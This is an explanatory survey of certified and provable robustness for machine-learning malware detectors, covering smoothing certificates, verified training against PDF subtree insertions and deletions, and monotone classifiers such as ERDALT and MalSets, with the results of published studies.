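A certificate for a benign file can guarantee that the detector misses an attack. If a detector certifies a benign document for five changes, it will classify as benign every file whose vector differs from that document's in up to five places. One of those files may be the same document with a malicious script added, which is a reverse mimicry attack.

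Defenders therefore have good reason to seek large radii for malicious files and small ones for benign files. A simple majority vote treats both classes alike. Huang and colleagues changed the rule to treat them differently in their work on Windows programs, arguing that attackers have little reason to make a benign file look malicious.

### Certificates for Windows programs

The system of Huang and colleagues, RS-Del, works on raw bytes. It deletes most of a program's bytes at random, closes the gaps, classifies the shortened copy and repeats this many times. Although the copies contain only deletions, the certificate also covers bytes that an attacker inserts or replaces. The certified number of edits is

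*r* = ⌊ log(1 + *ν* − *μ*) / log *q* ⌋

Here *q* is the probability of deleting each byte, *μ* is the share of votes for the winning class, and *ν* is the share that class needs to win. The half-brackets mean rounding down. As with ablation, an edit has no effect on a copy if the edited bytes were deleted from it.

Suppose *q* is 0.995 and the vote is unanimous. If each class needs half the votes, the formula certifies 138 edits for either class. If "malicious" needs only 30% of the votes and "benign" needs 70%, the limit rises to 240 edits for a malicious file and falls to 71 for a benign one. The lower threshold for "malicious" may also cause more benign files to be misclassified.

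Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly. The combination reached a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes. Each certificate took on the order of a thousand classifications, whereas checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10^308. RS-Del also reduced the success rates of several published attacks.

A radius of 128 bytes is not necessarily stronger than a smaller radius counted in features, because a byte is a very small unit. The page object in the "Hello, World!" file takes up about 140 bytes, so inserting that one object would exceed the limit if a PDF detector had the same certificate. With structural paths, adding another ordinary page may change no features if the file already has pages with the same paths.

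Attackers often put their changes in one continuous block, and a certificate can take advantage of this. The detector in *DRSM* (2023) limits the effect of such a block by classifying separate windows of a program. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar method that divides the file into equal-sized chunks and gives each chunk one vote.

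Suppose a program has a million bytes and the detector divides it into 100 chunks. An attacker who overwrites 5,000 consecutive bytes can affect at most two chunks. Changing two votes reduces the lead by at most four, so a lead of five is safe. The detector can classify every chunk, so the guarantee does not depend on a random sample. However, it depends heavily on the changed bytes being together, because 100 single-byte changes scattered across the program might affect every chunk.

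*Towards Certified Malware Detection* is closer to structural PDF detectors because it classifies programs using extracted features rather than raw bytes. Its detector divides 2,381 features into groups of about 50. To classify a program, it makes 50 copies of the program's features, sets some of the groups to zero in each copy, adds Gaussian noise to some of the remaining features, and takes a vote across the copies. The base classifier may confuse hidden features with genuine zeros because nothing marks them as hidden.

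The smoothed detector was 99.81% accurate on unaltered programs, compared with 99.75% for the same type of classifier without smoothing. When the researchers randomly disturbed 40% of the feature groups, the smoothed detector still caught 99.6% of the malware, while the unsmoothed one caught 87.0%. An attacker, though, would choose the most damaging disturbances. The researchers also rewrote real malware with a tool that changes a program's code but keeps its behaviour. The rewriting had almost no effect on either classifier, so this test couldn't show that smoothing helped.

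The certificate measures changes by l2 distance, not by the number of features changed. In the researchers' worked example, 90 of 100 copies vote "malicious", which gives a radius of about 0.23. Switching one binary feature from 0 to 1 is a change of 1 in l2 distance, so this certificate would not cover even one added structural path.

The proof also has a problem. The radius formula comes from the 2019 method for images, which adds Gaussian noise to every pixel. The 2026 detector adds noise to only some features, so many copies contain an attacker's change unaltered, and the original proof does not apply to them. The detector's high scores are evidence that it tolerates random damage, but its stated radius is not an established guarantee.

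## Can a detector be proved robust to whole inserted or deleted subtrees?

Voting on altered copies of a file can certify a detector against perhaps a dozen changed paths, but inserting one set of pages can change hundreds. Chen and colleagues describe a malicious PDF that got past Gmail's scanner after gaining 12,188 objects, all under `/Pages`. The newer detector in *A Feature Set of Small Size for the PDF Malware Detection* (2023) is 99.75% accurate, but the paper acknowledges that inserting, deleting or altering a subtree can defeat it too.

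Chen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2020) counted changed subtrees instead of changed features. They trained neural networks to keep classifying a malicious file as malicious whatever an attacker adds or removes under one entry of the root object. For each test file, they then checked whether they could prove that no such change would make the network classify it as benign.

### Counting changed subtrees

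The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of root entries whose subtrees differ, so adding pages and metadata gives a distance of 2, however many pages there are. The paper's formula collects the subtrees directly under both roots and removes those that the two files share. Read literally, the formula counts an altered subtree twice, because the old and new versions differ, but the paper's examples count it once.

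Chen and colleagues see most evasion attacks as searches that combine simple operations on the PDF tree, each an insertion or a deletion. If a detector withstands the simple operations, an attacker should need longer combinations to fool it. They defined five properties, all of which start from a malicious file and require the verdict to stay malicious:

| Property | What the attacker may do | Regions to check per test file |
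|---|---|---|
| Deletion in one subtree | Remove any paths under one root entry | 4.6 on average |
| Deletion in two subtrees | Remove any paths under two root entries | 9.9 on average |
| Insertion in one subtree | Add any paths under one of the 42 possible root entries | 42 |
| Insertion in 41 subtrees | Add any paths under all root entries but one | 42 |
| Insertion in 42 subtrees | Add any paths anywhere | 1 |

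A region is the set of feature vectors that one choice of subtrees allows. For deletion in one subtree, a file has one region per root entry. These malicious files average only 4.6 regions because they contain so little.

Each region includes far more vectors than an attacker could turn into working files. The metadata subtree has four features, so inserting it into a file without metadata can produce 15 new vectors. A real metadata object would match only a few of them. The regions also treat every path as independent, so they include vectors that no PDF tree can produce, in which a path is present but the object above it is missing.

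Deletion regions include cases where the attack itself has been removed, and the detector must still classify what remains as malicious. Unlimited insertion covers every vector that contains all of the malicious file's paths, so the detector must also flag any benign document that has them all.

Other edits fall outside the regions. Moving a script from one part of the file to another removes paths under one root entry and adds them under a second. Neither region contains a vector that has both lost and gained paths, so the separate proofs for insertion and deletion do not cover this move, although Chen and colleagues regard a model trained for both as covering it. Even a pure deletion can add paths, as removing the opening action from the "Hello, World!" file does.

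### Bounding a score over a whole region

The proof calculates limits on the network's score that hold for every vector in a region. A small example shows how. Suppose a detector uses two features, where *x₁* records an opening script and *x₂* records metadata. A malicious file has the script but no metadata, and the attacker may add metadata. So *x₁* = 1, and *x₂* can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The network calculates

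*h* = ReLU(2*x₁* − *x₂*)

score = *h* − 0.5*x₂*

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The limits then follow in three steps:

1. 2*x₁* is 2, so 2*x₁* − *x₂* lies between 1 and 2.
2. Both limits are positive, so ReLU changes nothing, and *h* also lies between 1 and 2.
3. 0.5*x₂* lies between 0 and 0.5, so the score is at least 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

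If the detector calls a file malicious whenever the score is positive, this certifies the verdict. The interval also covers values that no file has, such as *x₂* = 0.5, but the proof still holds. With 1,195 changeable features, the calculation still takes one pass through the network, computing a lower and an upper limit for each number, instead of 2^1,195 separate tests.

The limits in this example are exact, but simple intervals are often too wide. Suppose the second line were *h* + 0.5*x₂*. The same steps would give a range of 1 to 2.5, although the true range is 1.5 to 2. The lower limit combines the smallest *h*, which occurs when *x₂* is 1, with the smallest 0.5*x₂*, which occurs when *x₂* is 0. Such errors accumulate in a large network.

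Chen and colleagues used symbolic interval analysis, which reduces the problem by keeping formulas for as long as possible. Here it would keep *h* = 2 − *x₂*, substitute this into the score to get 2 − 0.5*x₂*, and find the exact range. One formula is not enough when the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, so the analysis encloses the output between two straight lines. If the input *z* lies between −1 and 2, ReLU(*z*) lies between ⅔*z* and ⅔(*z* + 1). This brings back some of the error, so a lower limit below zero doesn't prove that an attack exists, though one above zero still proves robustness.

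### Training with the worst case

The same limits can guide training. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that is large when the network gives a wrong answer confidently. Verified training adds the largest loss that any allowed change could cause:

*L* = *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + max *L*(*y*, *f*(*x̃*)), over all *x̃* in *D*(*x*)

Here *x* is the file's feature vector, *y* is its correct label, *f* is the network and *D*(*x*) is the allowed region. Finding the exact maximum is usually impractical, so interval analysis is used to compute an upper bound.

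For a malicious file with score *s*, a common loss is ln(1 + e^−*s*). The file in the example has a score of 2 before any attack, which gives an ordinary loss of 0.13. Its worst possible score, 0.5, gives a worst-case loss of 0.47, so the total is 0.60. Suppose training changes the weight on *x₂* in the second line from −0.5 to −0.2. The ordinary loss stays at 0.13 because *x₂* is 0 in the original file, so ordinary training would gain nothing from this change on this file. But the worst score rises to 0.8, which lowers the worst-case loss to 0.37 and the total to 0.50.

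Adversarial retraining, the older approach, estimates the worst case from altered examples, so its estimate is too low whenever a more damaging change exists. Verified training instead reduces an upper bound on the worst case. The bound may be too high, but lowering it limits the effect of every allowed change, including those no known attack would find.

Chen and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight and alternated between small batches of ordinary files, insertion regions and deletion regions. Their network had two hidden layers of 200 units each. Ordinary training took less than a minute on a desktop computer, while training for single insertions and deletions together took 84 minutes. Most of this time went to insertion, because every malicious file has 42 regions. Training for unlimited insertion alone, with one region per file, took six minutes.

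### Results on the Contagio files

The study used about 13,000 files from the Contagio collection for training and 6,146 for testing. The features were the 3,514 structural paths found in the training files. The parser could process 3,416 of the 3,448 malicious test files, and the certified accuracies below are calculated on those. The false positive rates are calculated on 2,698 benign test files. The last five columns give the certified accuracy for each property, and all figures are percentages.

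| Model | False positive rate | Delete in 1 | Insert in 1 | Delete in 2 | Insert in 41 | Insert in 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained on altered examples | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 0.26 | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training, single deletions | 0.33 | 99.77 | 0 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training, single insertions | 0.59 | 46.43 | 99.77 | 1.26 | 0 | 0 |
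| Verified training, unlimited insertion | 1.93 | 62.68 | 91.86 | 6.12 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Verified training, single insertions and deletions | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training, all three of these | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

The ordinary network already withstands most deletions, probably because malicious files tend to lack what benign files have, so a file with even less content still looks malicious. Its main weakness is insertion, for which it has no certified files.

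Training for single subtree insertions and deletions raises the certified accuracy for single insertions from 0 to 91.86%, but it also raises the number of false alarms on the benign test files from about 2 to 15. This model, called the single-subtree model below, also does well on deletion in two subtrees, which its training did not include. The 92.27% in the paper's abstract is the average of the model's first three certified accuracies. The 99.68% and 85.28% that the paper's conclusion gives for insertion and deletion are both deletion figures.

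Adding unlimited insertion to the training gives a model, called the unlimited-insertion model below, that is certified robust on about 89% of the malicious files however much an attacker adds. It produces 51 false alarms, more than three times as many as the single-subtree model. Within each type of training, larger limits also raise the false positive rate. The rate rises from 0.33% to 1.04% when training covers deletion in two subtrees instead of one, and from 0.59% to 2.30% when it covers insertion in 41 subtrees instead of one.

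Training a network to withstand insertions can make it less robust to deletions. After training for single insertions alone, certified accuracy for single deletions is 46%, about half that of the ordinary network. A network trained to ignore added benign content has to rely on the malicious traces in the file, so losing some of those traces probably does more damage. The monotone detectors in the same study had this weakness more severely, with about 99% certified accuracy for every kind of insertion and less than 9% for single deletions.

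Some of the certified accuracies must be too low. Unlimited insertion includes every insertion in one subtree, so a file certified against unlimited insertion is also certified against insertion in one subtree. The network trained only for unlimited insertion has 99.21% certified accuracy against it and should have at least that for single-subtree insertions, but the study reports 91.86%. The interval analysis evidently does not always give tighter limits for a smaller region.

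The ensemble's certified accuracy of 99.97% may be too high. The ensemble deletes each subtree in turn, classifies all the reduced versions with an ordinary network, and flags the file if the network classifies any version as malicious. An insertion into one subtree has no effect on the version that lacks that subtree. Chen and colleagues conclude that an insertion can't change the verdict, and they use the ensemble's accuracy on unaltered malicious files as its certified accuracy. But the attacker chooses the subtree, so the proof holds only if the network flags the original file whichever subtree is missing. The accuracy on unaltered files counts every malicious file for which the network flags at least one reduced version.

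### Proof and test on the same models

Chen and colleagues also attacked the models within the limits of each property. The attacker knew the whole model and altered feature vectors without having to build a file. The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns:

| Model | Property | Certified accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | Insert in 1 | 0% | 0% |
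| Retrained on altered examples | Insert in 1 | 0% | 84.6% |
| Retrained on altered examples | Insert in 42 | 0% | 94.7% |
| Single-subtree model | Insert in 1 | 91.86% | 99.97% |
| Single-subtree model | Delete in 2 | 85.28% | 91.04% |
| Unlimited-insertion model | Insert in 42 | 88.99% | 99.21% |

The proof does not rule out a better attack that would defeat the retrained model on every file, even though the model looks robust in the test. The attack used in the test appears to have been weak, because it did worse when it could add features in all 42 subtrees than when it was limited to one, although every insertion that succeeded in one subtree was still allowed. The true robust accuracy for unlimited insertion is therefore at most 84.6%, about ten percentage points below the measured figure.

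A certified accuracy of 0% doesn't show that the retrained model is fragile. Retraining on examples does nothing to keep the intervals narrow, so the analysis may fail even on files that no insertion could disguise. Verified training makes the network more robust and easier to analyse. For the single-subtree model, neither the proof nor the attack succeeded on 277 files, which leaves a gap of about eight percentage points.

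### Attackers who exceed the limits

Real attackers have no reason to change only one subtree, so Chen and colleagues tested whether verified training also helps against attackers the certificates do not cover.

The first of these attackers knew the whole model and could add or remove any features. It defeated the ordinary network on every file by changing at most 19 features, and the unlimited-insertion model by changing at most 68. After 200,000 steps, the single-subtree model still caught 7.38% of the files, while the retrained model caught 0.32%. This difference is the "7% higher" robustness in the paper's abstract. The small advantage may reflect a limitation of the attack, which stopped making progress against the single-subtree model after the first 60 steps.

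Most of the altered vectors did not correspond to working malware. Chen and colleagues built real PDFs from 495 of them for each model and ran the files in a sandbox. The number of files that both evaded the model and remained malicious was 6 for the ordinary network, 0 for the single-subtree model and 60 for the unlimited-insertion model. Evading the unlimited-insertion model had taken the most feature changes, so a test on vectors alone would have ranked these models differently.

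The next attacker worked with actual files, using an improved version of Xu and colleagues' automated search on 495 malicious PDFs. The search eventually defeated all four of these models on every file:

| Model | Fewest features changed in a successful evasion | Features changed before every file evaded | Edits needed before every file evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
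| Retrained on altered examples | 39 | 252 | 6 |
| Ensemble | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Single-subtree model | 159 | 475 | 43 |

Evading the single-subtree model took up to 3.6 times as many changed features as evading the ordinary network, and about 21 times as many edits. But in feature space, the attacker with full knowledge evaded the single-subtree model on almost 90% of the files with no more than 15 changes. Few of those feature vectors would give working malware.

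Chen and colleagues then adapted the search to the defence by spreading changes across different subtrees. Against the single-subtree model, the median number of edits fell from 11 to 8, while the median number of changed features (the l0 distance) rose from 228 to 289. This supports the earlier point that the l0 distance is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

The unlimited-insertion model was more robust. The original search was ineffective against it, partly because the search sometimes deleted the malicious part of the file. A version adapted to all three of the model's trained properties ran for three weeks and defeated the model on 56% of the files. The search had stalled by then, so the remaining 44% is an upper limit on the model's robustness to this kind of attack.

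The two models differed most clearly in a test with 250 reverse mimicry files. The unlimited-insertion model caught 50.8% of them, while the single-subtree model, the ordinary network, the retrained model and the ensemble caught none.

No certificate in the study covers these files, because the certificates start from whole malicious files. If the attacker transferred every path of a malicious file into the benign document, the result would be the same as inserting the benign document's paths into the malicious file, which unlimited insertion allows. But reverse mimicry transfers only the objects that seem necessary for the attack, so some of the original paths are missing and the proof no longer applies. The improvement may come from the model learning to give more weight to the original paths that remain.

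### From individual files to every possible file

A certificate for a file covers changes to that file, but a defender normally receives only the altered version and can't calculate a certificate for an original they have never seen. The 91.86% for single insertions therefore estimates the share of malicious files like those in the test set that would be robust to such an insertion. New malware may be less similar to the training files, and the share could then be much lower.

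*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses this problem with global properties, which must hold for every possible input, including files that do not yet exist. It argues that guarantees for individual inputs, which it calls "local", are inadequate when the data keep changing, as malware does.

No useful detector can have the simplest global property, that changing one feature never changes the verdict. An attacker could turn any feature vector into any other by changing one feature at a time, so if no single change affected the verdict, all files would receive the same one. Global properties therefore have to be more selective. Monotonicity restricts the effect of changes in only one direction, and another of the five properties in the 2021 work protects only verdicts given with high confidence.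 The researchers tested their method on Twitter spam and cryptojacking, the secret use of someone else's computer to mine cryptocurrency, but not on PDFs. The guarantees lowered the detection rate and slowed training.

Confidence also makes global proofs possible for neural networks more generally. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) joins two copies of a network and uses existing verification software to look for pairs of inputs that violate a global property. The researchers proved such properties for some of the four networks they tested and found counterexamples for others. The method handles only networks with two to five outputs, but a malware detector needs just two.

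In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise between local and global guarantees for decision trees. Their analysis uses no test data to find parts of the feature space where no allowed manipulation changes the prediction. They combine it with ordinary robustness checks to get a measure called resilience, which depends less than robustness does on which files are in the test set.

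Tree ensembles can also make exact local checks faster if their structure is restricted. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses such a restriction to check l∞ limits efficiently. For l0 limits the problem remains NP-hard even with these trees, so no known method is fast in every case, but the paper's algorithm was fast in its experiments.

In *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) wrote global rules by hand for networks that classify internet traffic as benign or malicious. One rule concerns scans by nmap, a tool that searches for open connections on a computer. If a connection comes soon enough after the previous one between the same two computers, and its first three packets are about the size of those in a typical scan, the network must classify it as malicious regardless of its other features.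 When the verification software found a counterexample, the researchers checked whether such traffic could exist and, if not, narrowed the rule. Some rules needed more than 40 rounds.

The rules helped the network handle unfamiliar data. The researchers trained it on traffic from 2017 to recognise attacks that overload a server, then tested it on traffic from 2018. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.56 with ordinary training and 0.91 with the rules. A network with certified robustness around each training example scored 0.58, barely better than with ordinary training.

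Verifying one rule with this method took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 parameters and five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million. The verified rules for server-overload attacks applied to 83% of the malicious test traffic, so the other 17% had no guarantee. Such rules would also be hard to write well for PDFs. A rule that every file with a script that runs on opening is malicious would be easy to state and verify, but it would block legitimate forms.

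Researchers have also begun to use malware detectors as test cases for verification software. *Case Study* (2024) applies such software to classifiers that detect malware or identify its family. *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (2026) provides a detector and a set of properties to check, both in standard file formats, which makes verification programs easier to compare.

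Gimenez and colleagues set no limit on the number of edits. They prove that any detector robust in their sense can be rewritten as a monotone detector with suitably transformed features.

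## What if added content can never make a file look safer?

The verified networks in the previous section were trained to withstand insertions, but the proof succeeded for only some files. A monotone detector is robust to insertions by construction. Its malice score never falls when a file gains a feature, so adding benign content can never make a malicious file look safer.

For two feature vectors, *x* ≤ *x′* means that no feature is smaller in *x′* than in *x*. With structural paths, *x′* has every path that *x* has and perhaps some others. A detector *f* is monotone if, for every such pair,

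*x* ≤ *x′* implies *f*(*x*) ≤ *f*(*x′*)

Suppose the detector flags a file *x*, so *f*(*x*) ≥ 0, and an attacker adds features to produce *x′*. Because *f* is monotonic, *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*) ≥ 0, so the detector also flags *x′*. This holds for any number of added features, so the certified radius for additions is unlimited. Monotonicity is a global property because the proof covers every file the detector flags, including files that don't exist yet.

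The guarantee does not cover removals, because removing a feature can lower the score. The all-zeros vector has the lowest score, so a monotone detector that flagged it would flag every file. Any useful monotone detector therefore classifies that vector as benign, and an attacker who removes enough features will eventually evade it, though the file may no longer do any harm. The number of removals the detector can withstand depends on the malicious file.

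### Removing the negative weights

The simplest monotone detector is a linear classifier with no negative weights. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, train one by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Suppose an ordinary classifier uses three of the structural paths from the earlier six-feature example, with invented weights:

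score = 3 × `/OpenAction/JS` − 2 × `/Metadata/Type` − 2 × `/Metadata/Length` − 1

A malicious file with an opening script and no metadata scores 2. Adding metadata lowers the score to −2, and the file passes as benign. If the two negative weights become zero, the file scores 2 with or without metadata.

In the same example, the monotone classifier also produces a false positive. A legitimate form with an opening script and metadata has the same vector as the disguised malware, so the ordinary classifier passes both and the monotone one flags both. Benign traces can still influence the constant (here −1) during training, but they cannot count in favour of a particular file.

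A neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation function never decreases, as with ReLU. Constraining only the last layer doesn't guarantee monotonicity, even if that layer's inputs are non-negative, because an earlier layer can turn an added feature into a smaller input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that it does, but their own models constrained every layer. They trained malware detectors on two million Windows programs and let an attacker with full knowledge of the model append any number of bytes. The constraint reduced evasion to almost 0% for the malware detectors and to exactly 0% for a spam filter.

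Decision trees can also be monotone. At each split, the training algorithm ensures that the branch for the larger feature value never predicts a lower score. A sum of such trees is monotone too. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the idea to logs of a running program, where each new line can never lower the probability that the program is malicious.

### The cost on a million Windows programs

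In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues tested monotone trees on more than 1.1 million Windows programs that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. They first asked which features an attacker could easily change, and in which direction. An attacker can easily add an import of a library function that the malware doesn't need, but removing one it does need may break the malware, so the researchers kept imports as features. They dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, because an attacker can easily switch to others. This left about 100,000 of the 200,000 features.

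Some features had to be redefined:

- An attacker can easily strip a digital signature from a program but can hardly obtain one from a trusted company, so the feature is 1 if the signature is missing.
- A program can load the same library function in two ways, and an attacker can swap one for the other, so a single feature covers both.
- A count of opened files became a series of yes-or-no features, such as "at least 32 files".

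A monotone detector can still use benign evidence that attackers cannot forge, such as the signature feature. Few benign traces in PDFs qualify, since anyone can add metadata or a page count.

The researchers chose five dates, trained on 500,000 scans from before each date and tested on the next 40,000. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of the malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call the difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". The ordinary detector also had all 200,000 features, so part of the difference may come from the features the monotone detector lacked and not from monotonicity.

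They recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either detector flagged it. In one test, a monotone detector caught 56% of the malware, an ordinary one caught 69%, and the two together caught 73% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. An attacker limited to the easy changes cannot hide the 56% that the monotone detector caught, but may be able to hide the other 17%.

Microsoft adopted a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than ordinary ones but catch some malicious files that those miss, so the service runs both. One of the monotone models blocked malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. These models ignore digital signatures, because criminals have impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting only well-known signers with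 a clean record, but their guarantee holds only if attackers cannot obtain those signatures.

The later paper *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* reports monotone classifiers that perform at least as well as those from earlier specialised methods on spam and cryptojacking data.

### Monotone detectors for PDFs

Chen and colleagues trained monotone detectors on the same PDFs and structural paths as their verified networks. They used boosted trees with at most two levels of splits and varied the number of trees. All figures are percentages:

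| Number of trees | False positive rate | Certified, any insertion | Certified, deletion in one subtree | Certified, deletion in two subtrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.89 | 98.91 | 5.74 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.78 | 99.04 | 7.67 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.78 | 99.06 | 8.78 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.78 | 99.06 | 8.78 | 0 |

The study's insertion figures are slightly too low because they use accuracy on all test files, which also counts false alarms on benign ones. A monotone detector is certified against insertions on every malicious file it flags, so the figure should equal its detection rate. Calculated from the published rates, the detection rates are about 99.5% to 99.7%.

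These detectors trained in at most eight minutes, far faster than the single-subtree model. But they raised about 50 false alarms on the 2,698 benign files, while an ordinary network raised two. At their false positive rate of 1.78%, the mail server from the first section would block 17,800 of its million harmless PDFs.

Monotonicity also simplifies the check for deletions. Deleting a whole subtree lowers the score at least as much as deleting part of it, so one test per subtree covers every partial deletion. Few files pass, which is partly reasonable because the deleted subtree may contain the attack, and a detector that flagged a file for its script should stop flagging it once the script is gone. The ordinary network probably withstood most deletions partly because it could treat missing benign content as suspicious, which a monotone detector cannot do.

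An attacker who had full knowledge of the model and could both add and remove features defeated all four monotone detectors on every malicious test file. The attack needed at most 15 feature changes, and at most six against the smallest detector. But when Chen and colleagues built real PDFs from 495 of the altered vectors for each detector, none was still malicious, because the attack had deleted the harmful part. The 15-change maximum therefore measures the model's weakness in feature space and is little evidence about working files. Attacks that combined removal with other changes did succeed on working files.

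The 100-tree detector also caught 48.8% of the reverse mimicry files, almost as many as the unlimited-insertion model. Monotonicity helps because it applies to every pair of vectors, including those that start from a benign document. If the inserted paths alone would trigger an alarm, the surrounding document cannot prevent it.

### ERDALT: learning which features to combine

In a 2025 security conference paper, Gimenez and colleagues asked whether other kinds of robust detector could avoid the drawback of monotonicity. They call a detector robust if no sequence of edits from an allowed set, however long, can change its verdict from malicious to benign.

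They first prove that a classifier is robust if it is monotone and no allowed edit can lower any feature. Structural paths meet the second condition only approximately, because one edit can switch some paths on and others off, as the opening action in the "Hello, World!" file showed.

Their second result goes the other way. Any robust detector is equivalent to a transformation of the features followed by a monotone function:

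*f*(φ(*P*)) = *m*(*g*(φ(*P*)))

Here *P* is the program, φ extracts its features, *g* transforms them and *m* is monotone. Such a transformation must exist because *g* can output the detector's own verdict, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. Robustness means that allowed edits never change this number from 1 to 0, so it is a feature that attackers cannot lower. A function *m* that returns this feature unchanged is monotone.

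The published proof uses scores instead of verdicts and assumes that allowed edits never lower the score. This assumption is stricter than the paper's definition of robustness, under which a score may fall as long as it stays above the threshold. A proof that used verdicts would not need the stricter assumption.

Monotone detectors can therefore, in principle, match any robust detector if they have the right features. But the result does not show how to find those features, since in the simple case *g* already does the classification. A robust detector also need not be monotone in its original features.

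ERDALT, short for "Empirically Robust by Design with Adversarial Linear Transformation", tries to learn *g* from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls by 1 and the count of the second rises by 1, so the features change by (−1, +1). Neither count is safe to use with a monotone detector, as a feature that attackers can only raise would be, but their sum stays the same. Incer and colleagues merged such features by hand, while ERDALT learns to merge them.

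Its first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and a monotone network classifies the results. During training, one penalty discourages wrong verdicts and another discourages any known attack from lowering an output of the first layer. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes from two edits and *L* is the first layer, then

*L*(δ₁ + δ₂) = *L*(δ₁) + *L*(δ₂)

If neither edit lowers an output, making both cannot lower it either, and the same holds for any number of edits. The detector is therefore provably robust if its training includes every possible change and the layer handles them all correctly. In practice, its training included 1,033 altered programs, so Gimenez and colleagues call ERDALT only empirically robust.

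They trained on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs and tested on 55,000 malicious programs from 550 families and 4,611 benign ones. To measure robustness, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The area under the curve again measures how well each detector ranks malicious programs above benign ones. All the detectors below started from EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features:

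| Detector | Area under the curve | Programs that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear first layer, without monotonicity | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with retraining on altered programs | 85.5% | 100% |
| Random forest without fragile features | 95.2% | 100% |

The monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one because adding content can lower many EMBER features, and monotonicity only protects against additions that raise features or leave them unchanged. For example, some features record each character's share of a program's text, and adding other characters lowers that share.

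The method in the last row simply discards every feature that a known attack lowered, yet it scored higher than ERDALT on both measures. It has no proof either, because an ordinary random forest is not monotone, and 200 programs are too few to rule out occasional evasions.

The researchers also hand-picked 40 features whose values are hard to lower without the malware's source code. Monotone trees using these features withstood every attack, but their area under the curve was only 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees. Gimenez and colleagues did not test ERDALT or the hand-picked features on PDFs.

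### MalSets: taking the maximum

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attribute part of the drawback to how ordinary networks combine features. The first layer gives each feature a list of numbers and adds up the lists for all the features present, so a benign feature with negative numbers can cancel evidence of malice. Their detector, MalSets, instead takes the largest number in each position.

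Suppose each feature has two numbers. MalSets works on Android apps, but structural paths can illustrate the calculation, with invented figures:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| `/OpenAction/JS` | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `/Pages/Count` | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Maximum before the attack | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| `/Metadata/Type`, added by the attacker | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Maximum after the attack | 0.9 | 0.6 |

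The last stage, called the head, is a weighted sum with no negative weights. If it doubles the first maximum, adds the second and subtracts 1.5, the score rises from 0.6 to 0.9. In general, if *S* is the set of original features, *o* the added ones and *r* the list of maxima, then

*r*(*S* ∪ *o*) = max(*r*(*S*), *r*(*o*)) ≥ *r*(*S*)

Larger maxima cannot lower the head's score, so the detector is monotone, meaning that adding content to a file never lowers its score. Earlier monotone networks needed constraints on every layer, but here the network that produces each feature's numbers can have negative weights because it processes each feature separately.

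MalSets also has no fixed list of features. A language model converts the text of each feature into 3,072 numbers, which a small network reduces to 200. The detector can therefore use feature names that did not exist during training. In the study's data, 85% of the distinct feature names in the test period were new. The 2013 structural detector for PDFs had a similar problem with new paths because its list of paths was fixed.

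The researchers used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021 and updated it every month with the correct labels for 400 apps, in most cases those it was least certain about. The results cover the last 30 months. The strongest of five attackers knew the whole model and could add up to 100 pieces of code from benign apps. The researchers calculated how these additions would change the features without building each altered app.

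| Detector | F1 score | Detected malware that evaded after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 37.5% | 100% |
| The same network, only the last layer non-negative | 17.5% | 100% |
| The same network, every layer non-negative | 13.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9% | 0% |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 48.1% | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4% | 0% |

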